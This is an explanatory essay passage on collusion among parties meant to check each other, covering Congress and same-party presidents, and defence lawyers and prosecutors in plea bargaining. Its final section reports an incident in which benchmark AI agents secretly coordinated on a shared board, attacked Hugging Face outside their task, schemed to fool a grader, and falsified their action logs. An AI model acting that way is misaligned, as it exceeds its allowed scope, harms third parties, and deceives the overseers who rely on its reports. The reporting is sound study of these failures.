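The alternating weeks were a better test than three inspections, but a weaker one than the surprise rechecks in Gujarat. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results, so its inspectors had good reason to be strict. The two sides would also report similar findings if both missed the same hidden defects, as an FAA inspector had with the door plug. To learn whether Boeing's inspectors stay strict now that the trial is over, the FAA would have to reinspect a random sample of the aircraft they approve, without warning.

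## Congress and a president of the same party

The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX had a Democratic majority, while the FAA answered to a Republican president, so the committee's leaders had little to lose by embarrassing the agency. The US Constitution relies on Congress to restrain presidents of every party for the public's benefit. But when the two main parties are far apart, Congress mostly investigates presidents from the party that doesn't control it. This is the hardest of the human cases to call collusion, because members who go easy on their own party's president do so openly and many of their voters approve.

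### Madison's argument

James Madison explained how the branches should restrain each other in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison begins by conceding that written limits on each branch's powers do not hold by themselves, so the branches have to keep one another within them.

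Madison argues that each branch needs "a will of its own". Its members should owe their jobs as little as possible to the other branches and should not depend on them for their pay. He makes an exception for judges, because the method of choosing them should above all secure qualified people, and because judges who serve for life soon stop feeling that they owe anything to whoever appointed them.

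Independent officials still need both the means and a motive to resist one another. The president's veto is one such means. Madison expects self-interest to supply the motive: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If a politician's own power depends on the power of his office, he will defend the office against encroachment. Citizens then don't need virtuous politicians, just as lysine buyers didn't need generous sellers as long as the sellers competed.

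Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it split into two chambers elected in different ways. He also doubted that a veto would be enough to protect the president, who might be too timid to use it. He suggested "some qualified connection" between the president and the weaker chamber, presumably the Senate, so that senators would support the president's rights without neglecting those of Congress. The essay doesn't explain what would limit this connection.

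Madison also relied on checks other than those between the branches. He called elections the primary control on government, and he expected the states and the national government to check each other. He also thought such a large country would contain too many different interests for an unjust majority to form easily.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an ambitious politician will defend the power of her office. A senator can win re-election, pass the laws she cares about and run for president without the Senate becoming any stronger. If she does fight for the powers of Congress, she takes on the effort and political risk herself but shares the benefit with 534 other members.

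### Parties that cross the branches

National parties did not exist when Madison wrote about rivalry between the branches of government, but within a few years he had helped found one. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, published in the Harvard Law Review in June 2006, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that parties had largely replaced that rivalry. The article caused controversy months before it was published, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves—Even Before Publication*.

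Levinson and Pildes accept that politicians are ambitious, but point out that they get what they want, mainly office and favourable policy, through parties, which have members in every branch. A president's party colleagues in Congress therefore gain when he succeeds, and his opponents gain when he fails, whichever branch ends up with more power. On this view, the United States has two systems of government and switches between them at elections. Under *divided government*, when the other party holds at least one chamber of Congress, the branches compete much as Madison hoped. Under *unified government*, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, they may almost stop competing.

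The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) distinguishes defending Congress from resisting a president of the other party, which can look like the same thing. It calls members whose principles depend on who is president "situational constitutionalists." In 2014 many Republicans accused Barack Obama of usurping Congress's powers when he offered millions of immigrants protection from deportation without a new law. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to spend money on a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, and 41 of the 53 Republican senators voted to let the declaration stand. Most Democrats defended Obama's action and opposed Trump's.

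### What a president and his party give each other

A president can sign bills sponsored by members of Congress from his party, appoint their allies as judges and officials, raise money for them and appear at their rallies. They can confirm his nominees, pass his programme and decline to investigate him. Declining to investigate requires no vote or explanation, because the majority party controls committee hearings and subpoenas.

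Presidents can also punish members of Congress from their own party, though not always successfully. In 1938 Franklin Roosevelt campaigned in primary elections against several fellow Democrats who had opposed him, and nearly all of them won. In June 2025 Donald Trump threatened to support a challenger to Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who opposed Trump's tax and spending bill. Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again.

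But most of the cooperation happens without threats or promises, because candidates for Congress from the president's party suffer when he becomes unpopular, and investigations make him unpopular. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 congressional hearings from 1953 to 2006 into alleged misconduct in the executive branch. They found that the president's approval rating fell when Congress spent more days on such hearings. Another 9,761 hearings examined the executive branch without alleging misconduct, and these had no detectable effect.

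Unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, so low approval might lead to investigations rather than result from them. To address this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress sat each month, which affects how much it can investigate but should not by itself change the president's popularity. That assumption is open to question, since Congress may sit longer in a crisis, so they also ran a survey experiment. In it, the same charges of misconduct damaged the president more when they came from a congressional committee than when they came from elsewhere.

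A committee chair who investigates her own party's president therefore harms herself. In Tirole's model, the equivalent would be an auditor whose pay fell whenever he handed over the log.

Some of this restraint comes from agreeing with the president rather than adjusting to him. A Republican member of Congress who thinks a Republican president's policy is right has no wish to investigate it, and would feel the same if the president never did her a favour.

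### Counting investigations

The first systematic count of congressional investigations suggested that party control hardly mattered. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed the investigations between 1946 and 1990 that had received at least 20 days of front-page coverage in the New York Times, and found them about as common under unified government as under divided government. A second edition in 2005 extended the study to 2002.

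A count like this gives every investigation above the threshold equal weight. Three investigations that each make the front page for 25 days count the same as three that each make it for 200 days. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) used Mayhew's list but accounted for the intensity of each investigation, and found more investigative activity under divided government.

The political scientists David Parker and Matthew Dull (2009) also included less famous investigations, covering 1,015 hearings between 1947 and 2004. They measured how often Congress investigated the executive branch, for how many days, and how many pages it published. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) summarises their results. Investigations were longer and more frequent under divided government, and more intense when the parties were further apart. The link also depended on conditions such as the strength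 of the parties and the different rules of the House and Senate.

Parker and Dull studied the House again in *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013) and again found that unified government reduced investigations. Committees that mainly distribute benefits to members' districts also investigated less, presumably because their members value the agencies that pay out the money.

The longest series, also by Kriner and Schickler, covers nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings from 1898 to 2014. Writing for Good Authority, they found that Congress investigated much less under unified government from 1898 to 1936, when the parties were far apart, and since 1981, as the parties have moved apart again. Between 1937 and 1980, however, conservative Southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, and Congress routinely investigated presidents of the majority's own party. The Democratic chairmen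 Martin Dies and Howard Smith attacked Roosevelt's New Deal agencies, and J. William Fulbright, another Democrat, challenged Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam.

This may largely explain Mayhew's result. All 18 years of unified government in his original period were in the years before 1981, when party loyalty was weak. They included 1954, when Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator, was investigating the army under a Republican president. Mayhew had no case of unified government at a time when the parties were strongly opposed, which is the case that worries Levinson and Pildes most.

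In 1994, under Bill Clinton, Democratic committees held narrow hearings on Whitewater, a failed property venture in which the Clintons had invested. Republicans won Congress that November, and a Senate committee then investigated the affair for more than a year. In 2017 Devin Nunes, the Republican leading the House inquiry into Russian interference in Trump's election, secretly met White House officials to share intelligence. Kriner and Schickler predicted that party loyalty would probably prevent a serious check on Trump. They were too pessimistic about the Senate, where a Republican-led committee eventually published five volumes on Russian interference.

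None of these counts can fully separate the effect of party control from the effects of everything else that changed with it. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* comes closer by using the 1913 constitutional amendment that let voters, rather than state legislatures, choose senators. House elections did not change. After the amendment, the Senate investigated far more under divided government, while the House showed little such increase. Madison seems to have been right that ambition drives politicians to resist a president, but their ambition is to please voters, who have party loyalties.

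### What the counts leave out

Congress also has reasons to examine its own side. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that committees hold oversight hearings early in a period of unified government, when their allies run the agencies. This is probably because the agencies are still following the previous administration's policies, and a hearing can help change those policies without hurting the new president.

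More investigation isn't necessarily better. An opposition party, like a monitor paid only for unwelcome findings, has good reason both to search hard and to exaggerate. According to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?*, Elise Bean, who runs a non-partisan training programme for congressional staff, warned against investigations meant only to damage a president. In a paper for Brookings, Paul Light examined the 100 most significant federal investigations between 1945 and 2012. He concluded that divided government neither prevented good investigations nor was the main source of bad ones, and that other factors better predicted an investigation's outcome.

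The legal scholar Gregory Elinson raises a more basic objection, that divided government has not produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers either. He argues that disagreements within parties matter more than which party holds which branch. His cases include the impeachments of Clinton and Trump. Both presidents faced a hostile House, but neither came close to conviction, because that takes two-thirds of the Senate and too few senators from the president's own party would vote for it. If Elinson is right, Levinson and Pildes were too hopeful about divided government, because an opposing party may block a president's immediate plans without reducing the powers his successor inherits.

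### What the voters chose

A defender of unified government can say that nothing is wrong with it. Parties announce their programmes, and voters who give one party the presidency and Congress presumably want its programme carried out. Under divided government, each party can blame the other for failure. In 2008 voters gave Democrats the presidency and both houses of Congress, and in 2010 the Democrats passed a health-care law without any Republican votes. Voters who disliked the results knew which party was responsible, and Republicans won the House that November.

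This is a strong defence of passing laws together but a weaker defence of not investigating, because voters can punish a party only for what they know about, and investigations are one way they find out. The majority also cannot consent on everyone's behalf. Madison wanted the Constitution to protect one part of society from another as well as from its rulers, so the minority is part of the principal too. When the president breaks a law that mainly protects the minority, a loyal majority in Congress has little reason to object. The courts may still object, but only if someone can bring a case, and they depend on the other branches to enforce their rulings.

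A principal may welcome some cooperation between actors meant to oppose each other, as voters may when Congress and the president pursue a common programme. "Collusion" fits better when members of Congress suppress evidence about their own party's president that they would have pursued under a president of the other party. Even then, anyone who follows politics can see much of the cooperation, unlike that behind Enron's accounts or the lysine producers' quotas.

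### Can a state made of opposed parts act as one agent?

In this question, "agent" is used in the philosophical sense of something that forms aims and acts on them consistently. People talk about states this way when they say that America wants something or has broken a promise. A state whose parts work against one another may have no consistent aims, even if each part does.

Suppose that a balanced budget comes before a legislature of three equal blocs, which vote separately on three proposals.

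| | Cut taxes? | Keep spending the same? | Avoid new borrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each bloc's position makes sense, but the legislature has voted for three things that cannot all happen. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Congress can create the same problem because it sets taxes, spending and a debt limit in separate laws. In 2011 a Republican House and a Democratic president settled a dispute over the limit only on the day the Treasury had said its borrowing power would run out.

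Party discipline is one way to avoid budget decisions that conflict with each other. Leaders agree on a consistent package, and members vote for all of it, including the parts they dislike. In July 2025, under unified Republican government, a single act cut taxes and raised the debt limit by $5 trillion, so it authorised the borrowing that it required.

Other countries also need to know whether a president speaks for the whole state. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Republican-controlled Senate refused to ratify it. Domestic reformers, too, have an interest in a government that can act. Balkinization (2026) argues that effective public policy requires some concentration of national power, and includes abolitionists, workers and civil rights activists among those who have had reason to know this.

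So the party bond that weakens the checks between branches also helps the state act like one agent. It resembles Madison's "qualified connection", but without the limits. Still, members of the same party disagree with each other. Republicans controlled both chambers when George W. Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts died in 2005, and again when the Senate rejected a repeal of Obama's health-care law in 2017. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, stopped Joe Biden's main spending bill in 2021. Members independent enough to block their own president's plans are also the most likely to support an investigation of that president.

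A gain in coherence does not always require an equal loss of scrutiny. A state needs a single decision on its budget or a treaty, but it can tolerate several people asking awkward questions about the results. Letting the minority demand documents, but not veto laws, restores some of the check and leaves the majority free to govern.

### Letting the minority investigate

In Germany, the majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, chooses the chancellor, so the government and the majority are always on the same side and a check that depended on divided control would never work. Article 44 of the constitution therefore requires the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry whenever a quarter of its members demand one. Under a 2001 law, a quarter of the committee's members can also insist on hearing particular evidence unless it is inadmissible or unobtainable. The majority cannot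 prevent the inquiry, but it still holds most of the committee's seats and writes the main report.

The device fails if the opposition is too small. After Germany's 2013 election, the two largest groups governed together with about four-fifths of the seats, leaving the opposition short of the required quarter. The Bundestag temporarily changed its rules so that 120 members, fewer than a fifth, could use the device.

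The right of a quarter of members to force an inquiry can also fail if the opposition is divided. In the 2025 election the Greens and the Left together won 149 of the 630 seats, nine short of a quarter. The far-right AfD won 152, six short. The Greens and the Left could therefore force an inquiry only with help from the AfD or from members of the governing parties. Lowering the threshold would let them do it without that help, but would also let the AfD start inquiries by itself.

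David Fontana (2009) considers this difficulty in a wider study of what he calls "government in opposition", rules that give losing parties a share of governing power. He sees these rules as beneficial because they constantly restrain the winners and give the losers more reason to accept the result and prepare to govern. He also discusses the danger of stalemate and the danger that a losing party will use its powers against democracy, which he calls the Weimar problem after the German republic that Hitler destroyed. The power to investigate seems safer than most in both respects because it blocks no laws, although a party can use an inquiry to harass its enemies.

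Legislative minorities in the United States have much weaker tools. A 1928 law requires federal agencies to give information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, or any five of the Senate's. Democrats used it in 2017 to seek records about Trump's lease of a government building for a hotel, and sued when his administration refused. An appeals court allowed the suit in 2020. The Biden administration, although Democratic, asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, as Madison would have expected an executive to do. The members dropped the case in 2023 and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling, so it is still unclear whether members can enforce the law in court.

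A minority can do more if it finds a few allies in the majority. If 218 members of the House sign a *discharge petition*, they can bring a bill to a vote against the wishes of House leaders. In November 2025 four Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Trump had resisted for months. Once it was clear the vote would happen, Trump told Republicans to support the bill, and the House passed it by 427 votes to 1.

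## Prosecutors and defence lawyers who meet every day

A criminal defendant sees much less of her lawyer's work than voters see of Congress's, because her lawyer and the prosecutor often settle her case in a conversation she isn't present for.

American criminal law relies on prosecutors and defence lawyers to oppose each other. The prosecutor presents evidence against the defendant. The defence lawyer looks for gaps in it, questions the witnesses and challenges anything the police obtained illegally, and then a jury or judge decides. The defence lawyer therefore checks the prosecutor on behalf of the defendant, who is the principal. The public is also a principal, since it wants courts to free the innocent and expose police misconduct. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, states must provide a lawyer for anyone who faces a felony charge and cannot afford one,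 so many defendants depend on a lawyer whom someone else chose and pays.

### How few cases reach a trial

Most defendants give up their trial in a *plea bargain*, pleading guilty in return for a lesser charge or a shorter sentence. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*, defendants pleaded guilty in 97.7 per cent of the 66,662 federal cases that ended in a sentence in fiscal year 2025. That figure leaves out defendants who were never convicted, but U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Method of Disposition* includes them. Of 74,684 federal defendants in 2024, 91 per cent pleaded guilty, 7 per cent had their charges dismissed, and 1,723, or about 2 per cent, went to trial. Judges and juries acquitted 220 of those tried.

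The share of federal cases that go to trial varies a good deal by crime. About a quarter of murder cases that ended in a sentence went to trial, but only 0.3 per cent of immigration cases did, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*.

State courts handle far more criminal cases, and trials are about as rare there. Juries decide around 2 per cent of felony cases, according to the *2023 State-of-the-States Survey of Jury Improvement Efforts*. The survey estimates that state courts held 148,558 jury trials of all kinds in 2007 and 125,222 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced the number much further. In North Carolina, juries produced 498 of the 26,079 felony convictions covered by the UNC School of Government's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report*, so about 98 per cent came from pleas. Nationwide, more than 90 per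 cent of criminal cases end in pleas, according to a 2023 American Bar Association report cited by FlaglerLive.

A plea can be a sensible choice, even for an innocent person. Suppose a defendant faces ten years in prison if a jury convicts her, and the prosecutor offers two. Going to trial gives her a shorter sentence on average only if her chance of conviction is below one in five. She doesn't know her chance, so she asks her lawyer. If it is one in ten but the lawyer says one in two, she will take the two years and never find out what a jury would have done. Tirole's successors would call the lawyer's advice soft information, because she cannot check it.

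### Blumberg's double agents

The sociologist Abraham Blumberg had practised law for many years in the criminal courts of a large American city. In *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967), he called the defence lawyer a "double agent" who seems to work for the client but mainly serves the court. The court has more cases than it can try, so it needs guilty pleas, and the defence lawyer is the best person to obtain them because the defendant trusts her.

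In return, according to Blumberg, the court helped defence lawyers collect and justify their fees. Criminal lawyers collected their fees in advance, often in instalments before each court appearance, because a client in prison is unlikely to pay. If a jailed client fell behind, the lawyer could ask the judge for a postponement. The judge would usually grant it, knowing that another few weeks in a cell would pressure the family to find the money. Judges also sat through passionate speeches that lawyers made mostly to show clients they were earning their fees. Afterwards the opposing lawyers would chat amiably, sometimes with the judge.

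Blumberg also had figures from a sample of 724 men who pleaded guilty in one large court between 1962 and 1964. Asked who first suggested the plea, 407 named their own lawyer and only 67 named the prosecutor. Nearly half said their lawyer raised it at the first meeting. Court-assigned lawyers did so most often (60 per cent) and privately hired lawyers least often (35 per cent). In interviews with probation officers after the plea, only 95 of the men admitted their guilt and 373 said they were innocent, although he thought many of the 373 were trying to save face.

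Blumberg's figures don't fully support his conclusions. A loyal lawyer should explain a possible plea, and may well raise it on the first day if the evidence is strong. The survey shows that lawyers had great influence over their clients, but not whether they used it for the client or the court. Blumberg claimed no methodological rigour for his observations. He also rejected the idea of a conspiracy and blamed a court organisation trying to cope with too many cases.

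Eisenstein and Jacob (1977), in *Felony Justice*, gave a less sinister account after studying felony courts in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit. They treated the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer, along with clerks and bailiffs, as a *courtroom work group* whose members work together every day and depend on one another to get the job done. The members disagree about individual cases, but they all want to do justice, dispose of the caseload, avoid surprises and stay on good terms. Trials are slow and their outcomes uncertain, so a negotiated plea often suits everyone in the group, to which the defendant only partly belongs.

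In their *Authors' Reply* to Schumann's review, Eisenstein and Jacob denied that the character of the work group "determines" how many cases end without a contest. They pointed to the original charge, the defendant's characteristics and the strength of the evidence. This matters for any accusation of collusion, because a lawyer who recommends a plea when the evidence is overwhelming may be reacting only to the evidence.

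### One client against the next twenty

The prosecutor and defence lawyer will meet again next week, probably over a different defendant's case. Dealing with each other repeatedly lets them keep unwritten bargains, as it did for the lysine producers. The prosecutor can return telephone calls, share evidence early and make decent offers. In return, the defence lawyer can skip motions that are unlikely to succeed and persuade her clients to accept an offer she has discussed with him. Either lawyer can lose these favours by becoming known as unreasonable.

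An invented case shows how this can hurt a client even if the lawyer has no selfish motive. Suppose the police may have searched the client's car illegally. A motion to exclude what they found would shorten his sentence by six months on average, but the prosecutor would need a week to answer it. In annoyance, he would add a month to his plea offers in the lawyer's next twenty cases. The motion would therefore save this client six months and add 20 months to the sentences of her later clients. If she cares about them all equally, she will not file it. But she owes her loyalty to each client separately, and this client would serve an average of six extra months to benefit the others without having been asked.

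The relationship restrains the prosecutor too. If he hides a weakness in his evidence or breaks a promise, the lawyer can advise her later clients to refuse his offers, and his office does not have time to take all their cases to trial. A lawyer who appears at the courthouse only once could not make that threat. Lee and Ropp (2020), in *Sometimes I'm Just Wearing the Prosecutor Down*, concluded from an exploratory study that individual defence lawyers can change the course of a case through how they negotiate and advise. In another study of defence lawyers, *Demystifying the Plea Process* (2025), many distinguished sharply between counselling clients and moving them towards a decision, which Blumberg would presumably have expected them to say.

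The threat of a trial also depends on whether the lawyer can conduct one. The National Center for State Courts' *Preserving the Future of Juries and Jury Trials* describes a loop in which fewer trials leave lawyers and judges less prepared for them, which increases the pressure to bargain and makes trials rarer still.

If close ties to the court harmed clients, insiders' clients should do worse than outsiders'. Nardulli (1986), in *Insider Justice*, looked for such differences among almost 7,500 felony defendants in nine courts in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Michigan, and found few patterns. This is evidence against Blumberg, but it isn't strong, because defendants and lawyers often choose each other, so an insider may have easier or harder cases than an outsider. Also, if outsiders adopt local practices as soon as they arrive, the two groups will get similar results even if the court treats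 all defendants badly.

### Every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia

The way Philadelphia assigned lawyers in murder cases dealt with the first of these problems. From April 1993 the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. The order of defendants in a clerk's logbook therefore determined which kind of lawyer each one got, much as drawing lots matched auditors to plants in Gujarat.

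Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005. Many changed lawyers early on, because of a conflict of interest or because the family found money to hire someone. By the formal arraignment (the hearing on the charges), only 59.2 per cent of those first assigned a public defender still had one, while 15.5 per cent of the others had acquired one. To keep the comparison fair, they compared defendants by first assignment and then scaled up the difference. Of those first assigned a private lawyer, 26.2 per cent received life sentences, against 19.5 per cent of those first assigned a public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Because the first assignment changed the chance of having a public defender by only 43.7 percentage points, the estimated reduction in life sentences from having one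 is 6.7 ÷ 0.437, or about 15 points. Allowing for the defendants' records and charges raises it to 16.

| Outcome | Defendants first assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No clear difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a 19% fall) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (a 62% fall) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (a 24% fall) |
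| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher (a 76% rise) |

The results for life sentences and time in prison are solid, but the one for murder convictions is weaker. Without adjusting for records and charges, the effect shrinks to 5 points, which could be chance, and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes. Death sentences were too rare for any conclusion. Anderson had once worked in another unit of the Defender Association, but the outcomes come from court records.

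The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with Blumberg's argument, because the public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often but got much less prison time. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which kept them from being convicted of murder. Private lawyers' clients went to trial more often but were convicted no less often. So the share of a lawyer's clients who plead guilty is a poor measure of whether the lawyer has betrayed them.

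Anderson and Heaton also interviewed judges and lawyers to find out why the results differed. They concluded that the appointed lawyers prepared less, largely because of how they were chosen and paid. The city paid a flat $1,333 for a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for preparing one that went to trial. In comparable federal cases, where the defendant could have faced the death penalty but prosecutors were not seeking it, lawyers put in a median of 436 hours. For that many hours, $2,000 would come to less than $5 an hour. The city also paid up to $400 for each day in court, so a five-day trial brought the lawyer about $3,800 in total, whether or not she had prepared. These lawyers had a financial reason to fight in open court but prepare little, which is nearly the reverse of what Blumberg described.

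They also depended on judges, who chose them and had to approve any money for expert witnesses. The Defender Association had its own budget for experts and put two lawyers and at least one investigator on every case.

Elsewhere, flat fees seem to encourage lawyers to end cases quickly rather than take them to needless trials. According to the working paper *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, appointed lawyers on flat fees reported spending 11 per cent fewer hours on their cases, finished them 25 per cent sooner, and were 36 per cent more likely to close a case on the day they first met the defendant. Whether flat fees encourage quick endings or needless trials presumably depends on whether a trial brings extra pay.

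The Philadelphia study gives another reason to be careful with Nardulli's result. When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, as most earlier researchers had done, the difference in murder convictions disappeared and the difference in life sentences fell to about 5 points. This comparison hid most of the effect because defendants had sorted themselves among lawyers.

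### Donations to judges in Houston

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the judges who appoint defence lawyers have to win elections, and the lawyers can give money to their campaigns. Sukhatme and Jenkins (2021), in *Pay to Play?*, matched campaign donations to 290,633 felony cases between January 2005 and May 2018. Judges typically gave lawyers who had donated to them more than twice as many cases as they gave other lawyers, although Texas law provides for appointment by rotation. The average donor earned $31,081 in fees from the judge she had supported. Sukhatme and Jenkins put the return at more than 27 times the donation. (That is income before the lawyer's costs and time, so it overstates the profit.)

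One lawyer gave a judge $9,000 over about ten years. The judge appointed him to at least 1,974 cases, and the lawyer earned more than $870,000 in that courtroom from 2014 onwards. He had earlier missed the same federal filing deadline for two clients on death row, and Texas later executed both men.

Nobody has proved that judges gave appointments in exchange for donations. Lawyers who want a lot of court work might both donate more and ask for more cases, and a judge may prefer people she knows. But donors and non-donors had similar education and experience, and many lawyers made their first donation soon after they became eligible for appointments, which may mean they donated to get them.

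Donors were, if anything, less successful than other lawyers at getting charges reduced or dismissed, winning acquittals and keeping clients out of prison. Sukhatme and Jenkins think this may be because the donors took on too many cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges chose donors for their skill. The study covers a single county, but trial judges who control appointments in California, Georgia, Ohio and several other states also accept lawyers' donations.

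If there was a side deal in Harris County, it was between the defence lawyer and the judge, and no prosecutor had to take part. A lawyer whose income depends on a judge has good reason not to annoy the judge with long hearings, and the prosecutor benefits without offering anything.

### Service to the client or collusion

A defence lawyer colludes against her client if she accepts a worse deal than she could get him in order to stay on good terms with the prosecutor or the judge. Outsiders can rarely tell when this happens, because an experienced negotiator who gets her clients the best available terms will also file few motions, have friendly conversations with prosecutors and end most cases with a plea.

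A defence lawyer who is about to retire or move to another county no longer needs the local prosecutor's goodwill, so her last months there would help show how the relationship affected her clients. If she starts filing more motions and wins better terms for similar clients, she was probably holding back before. If her results get worse because the prosecutor has less reason to be generous, her earlier clients were benefiting from the relationship.

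Courts could also randomly assign defendants to either local lawyers or equally experienced, equally paid lawyers from elsewhere. Or independent lawyers could read a random sample of closed files, with the outcomes removed, and judge how strong the evidence was and how much the defence lawyer should have investigated before recommending a plea.

The studies in Philadelphia and Houston did none of this. The Defender Association represented nearly all of Philadelphia's poor defendants in cases other than murder, so its lawyers dealt with the city's prosecutors constantly. They still did much better for their clients than the private lawyers did, so daily contact evidently does not prevent good work. But a small group of private lawyers took most of the appointments, so many of them were regulars too, and the comparison cannot show whether complete strangers would have done better or worse than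 either group. The private lawyers' main failing was neglect. If they skipped the investigation because the city paid so little for it, they would have skipped it whatever the prosecutor did, and "collusion" is the wrong word for most of what Anderson and Heaton found. The word fits Blumberg's judges and lawyers better, since they exchanged favours that harmed the defendant, but there is little evidence of this beyond his own observations.

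A plea can also serve the client and still fail the public. In the case of the searched car, the prosecutor might offer a very short sentence if the lawyer drops her motion. The lawyer would be right to recommend the offer and the client right to accept it. But no judge would then examine the search, and the officer could keep searching other people's cars in the same way.

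## AI agents meant to work separately

Prosecutors and defence lawyers learn to cooperate because they meet every day. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had given separate tasks and meant to keep apart found a way to talk to one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Researchers have also run experiments to see how readily AI agents help each other work against the arrangement they are in, but the results are less dramatic and harder to interpret.

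### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent in the test receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own closed computing environment, and let some run for days. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

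All the agents installed software from one shared store, and some noticed other agents' activity there. On 8 July one of them asked for help by creating a folder in the store and putting its question in the folder's name. Others found the folder and replied in the same way. One agent that came across the messages wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on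 GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents soon organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed on signals for reserving shared files or vetoing a plan. Anybody could post under any name, so on the last day some began signing their messages cryptographically.

On 11 July most of the agents then using the board turned to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face locked them out two days later. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined because they thought it would help the group's project and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

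Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. That share may not hold for AI agents in general, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat.

### Fooling a check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the imagined grader.

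METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents could already generate the flags and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Both organizations found that agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, and found little or no sign that they wanted to deceive people.

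In Tirole's model, the auditor and the manager collude only if both gain. But some of these agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would teach the others something about the grader, and a few pressed agents that were nearly out of time to volunteer. Another agent proposed leaving behind small alarms that would report on the grader after an agent had finished, but it removed its own alarm minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

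### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

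The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of them an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits to do the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. An investigator who needs a company's permission to investigate has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an auditor who depends on the company's fees. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

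METR's remit did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the incident, and that training sometimes rewarded it. The research model had also trained during a period when agents were already leaving each other messages. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, so they may have treated requests from strangers on the board as instructions.

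### A failure of separation

OpenAI needed these agents to work separately because each result was supposed to show what a model could do alone. The agents clearly adjusted their conduct to one another, as colluders do, but OpenAI had not asked any of them to oppose or watch another. The nearest human parallel is the KPMG staff who shared answers to their training tests.

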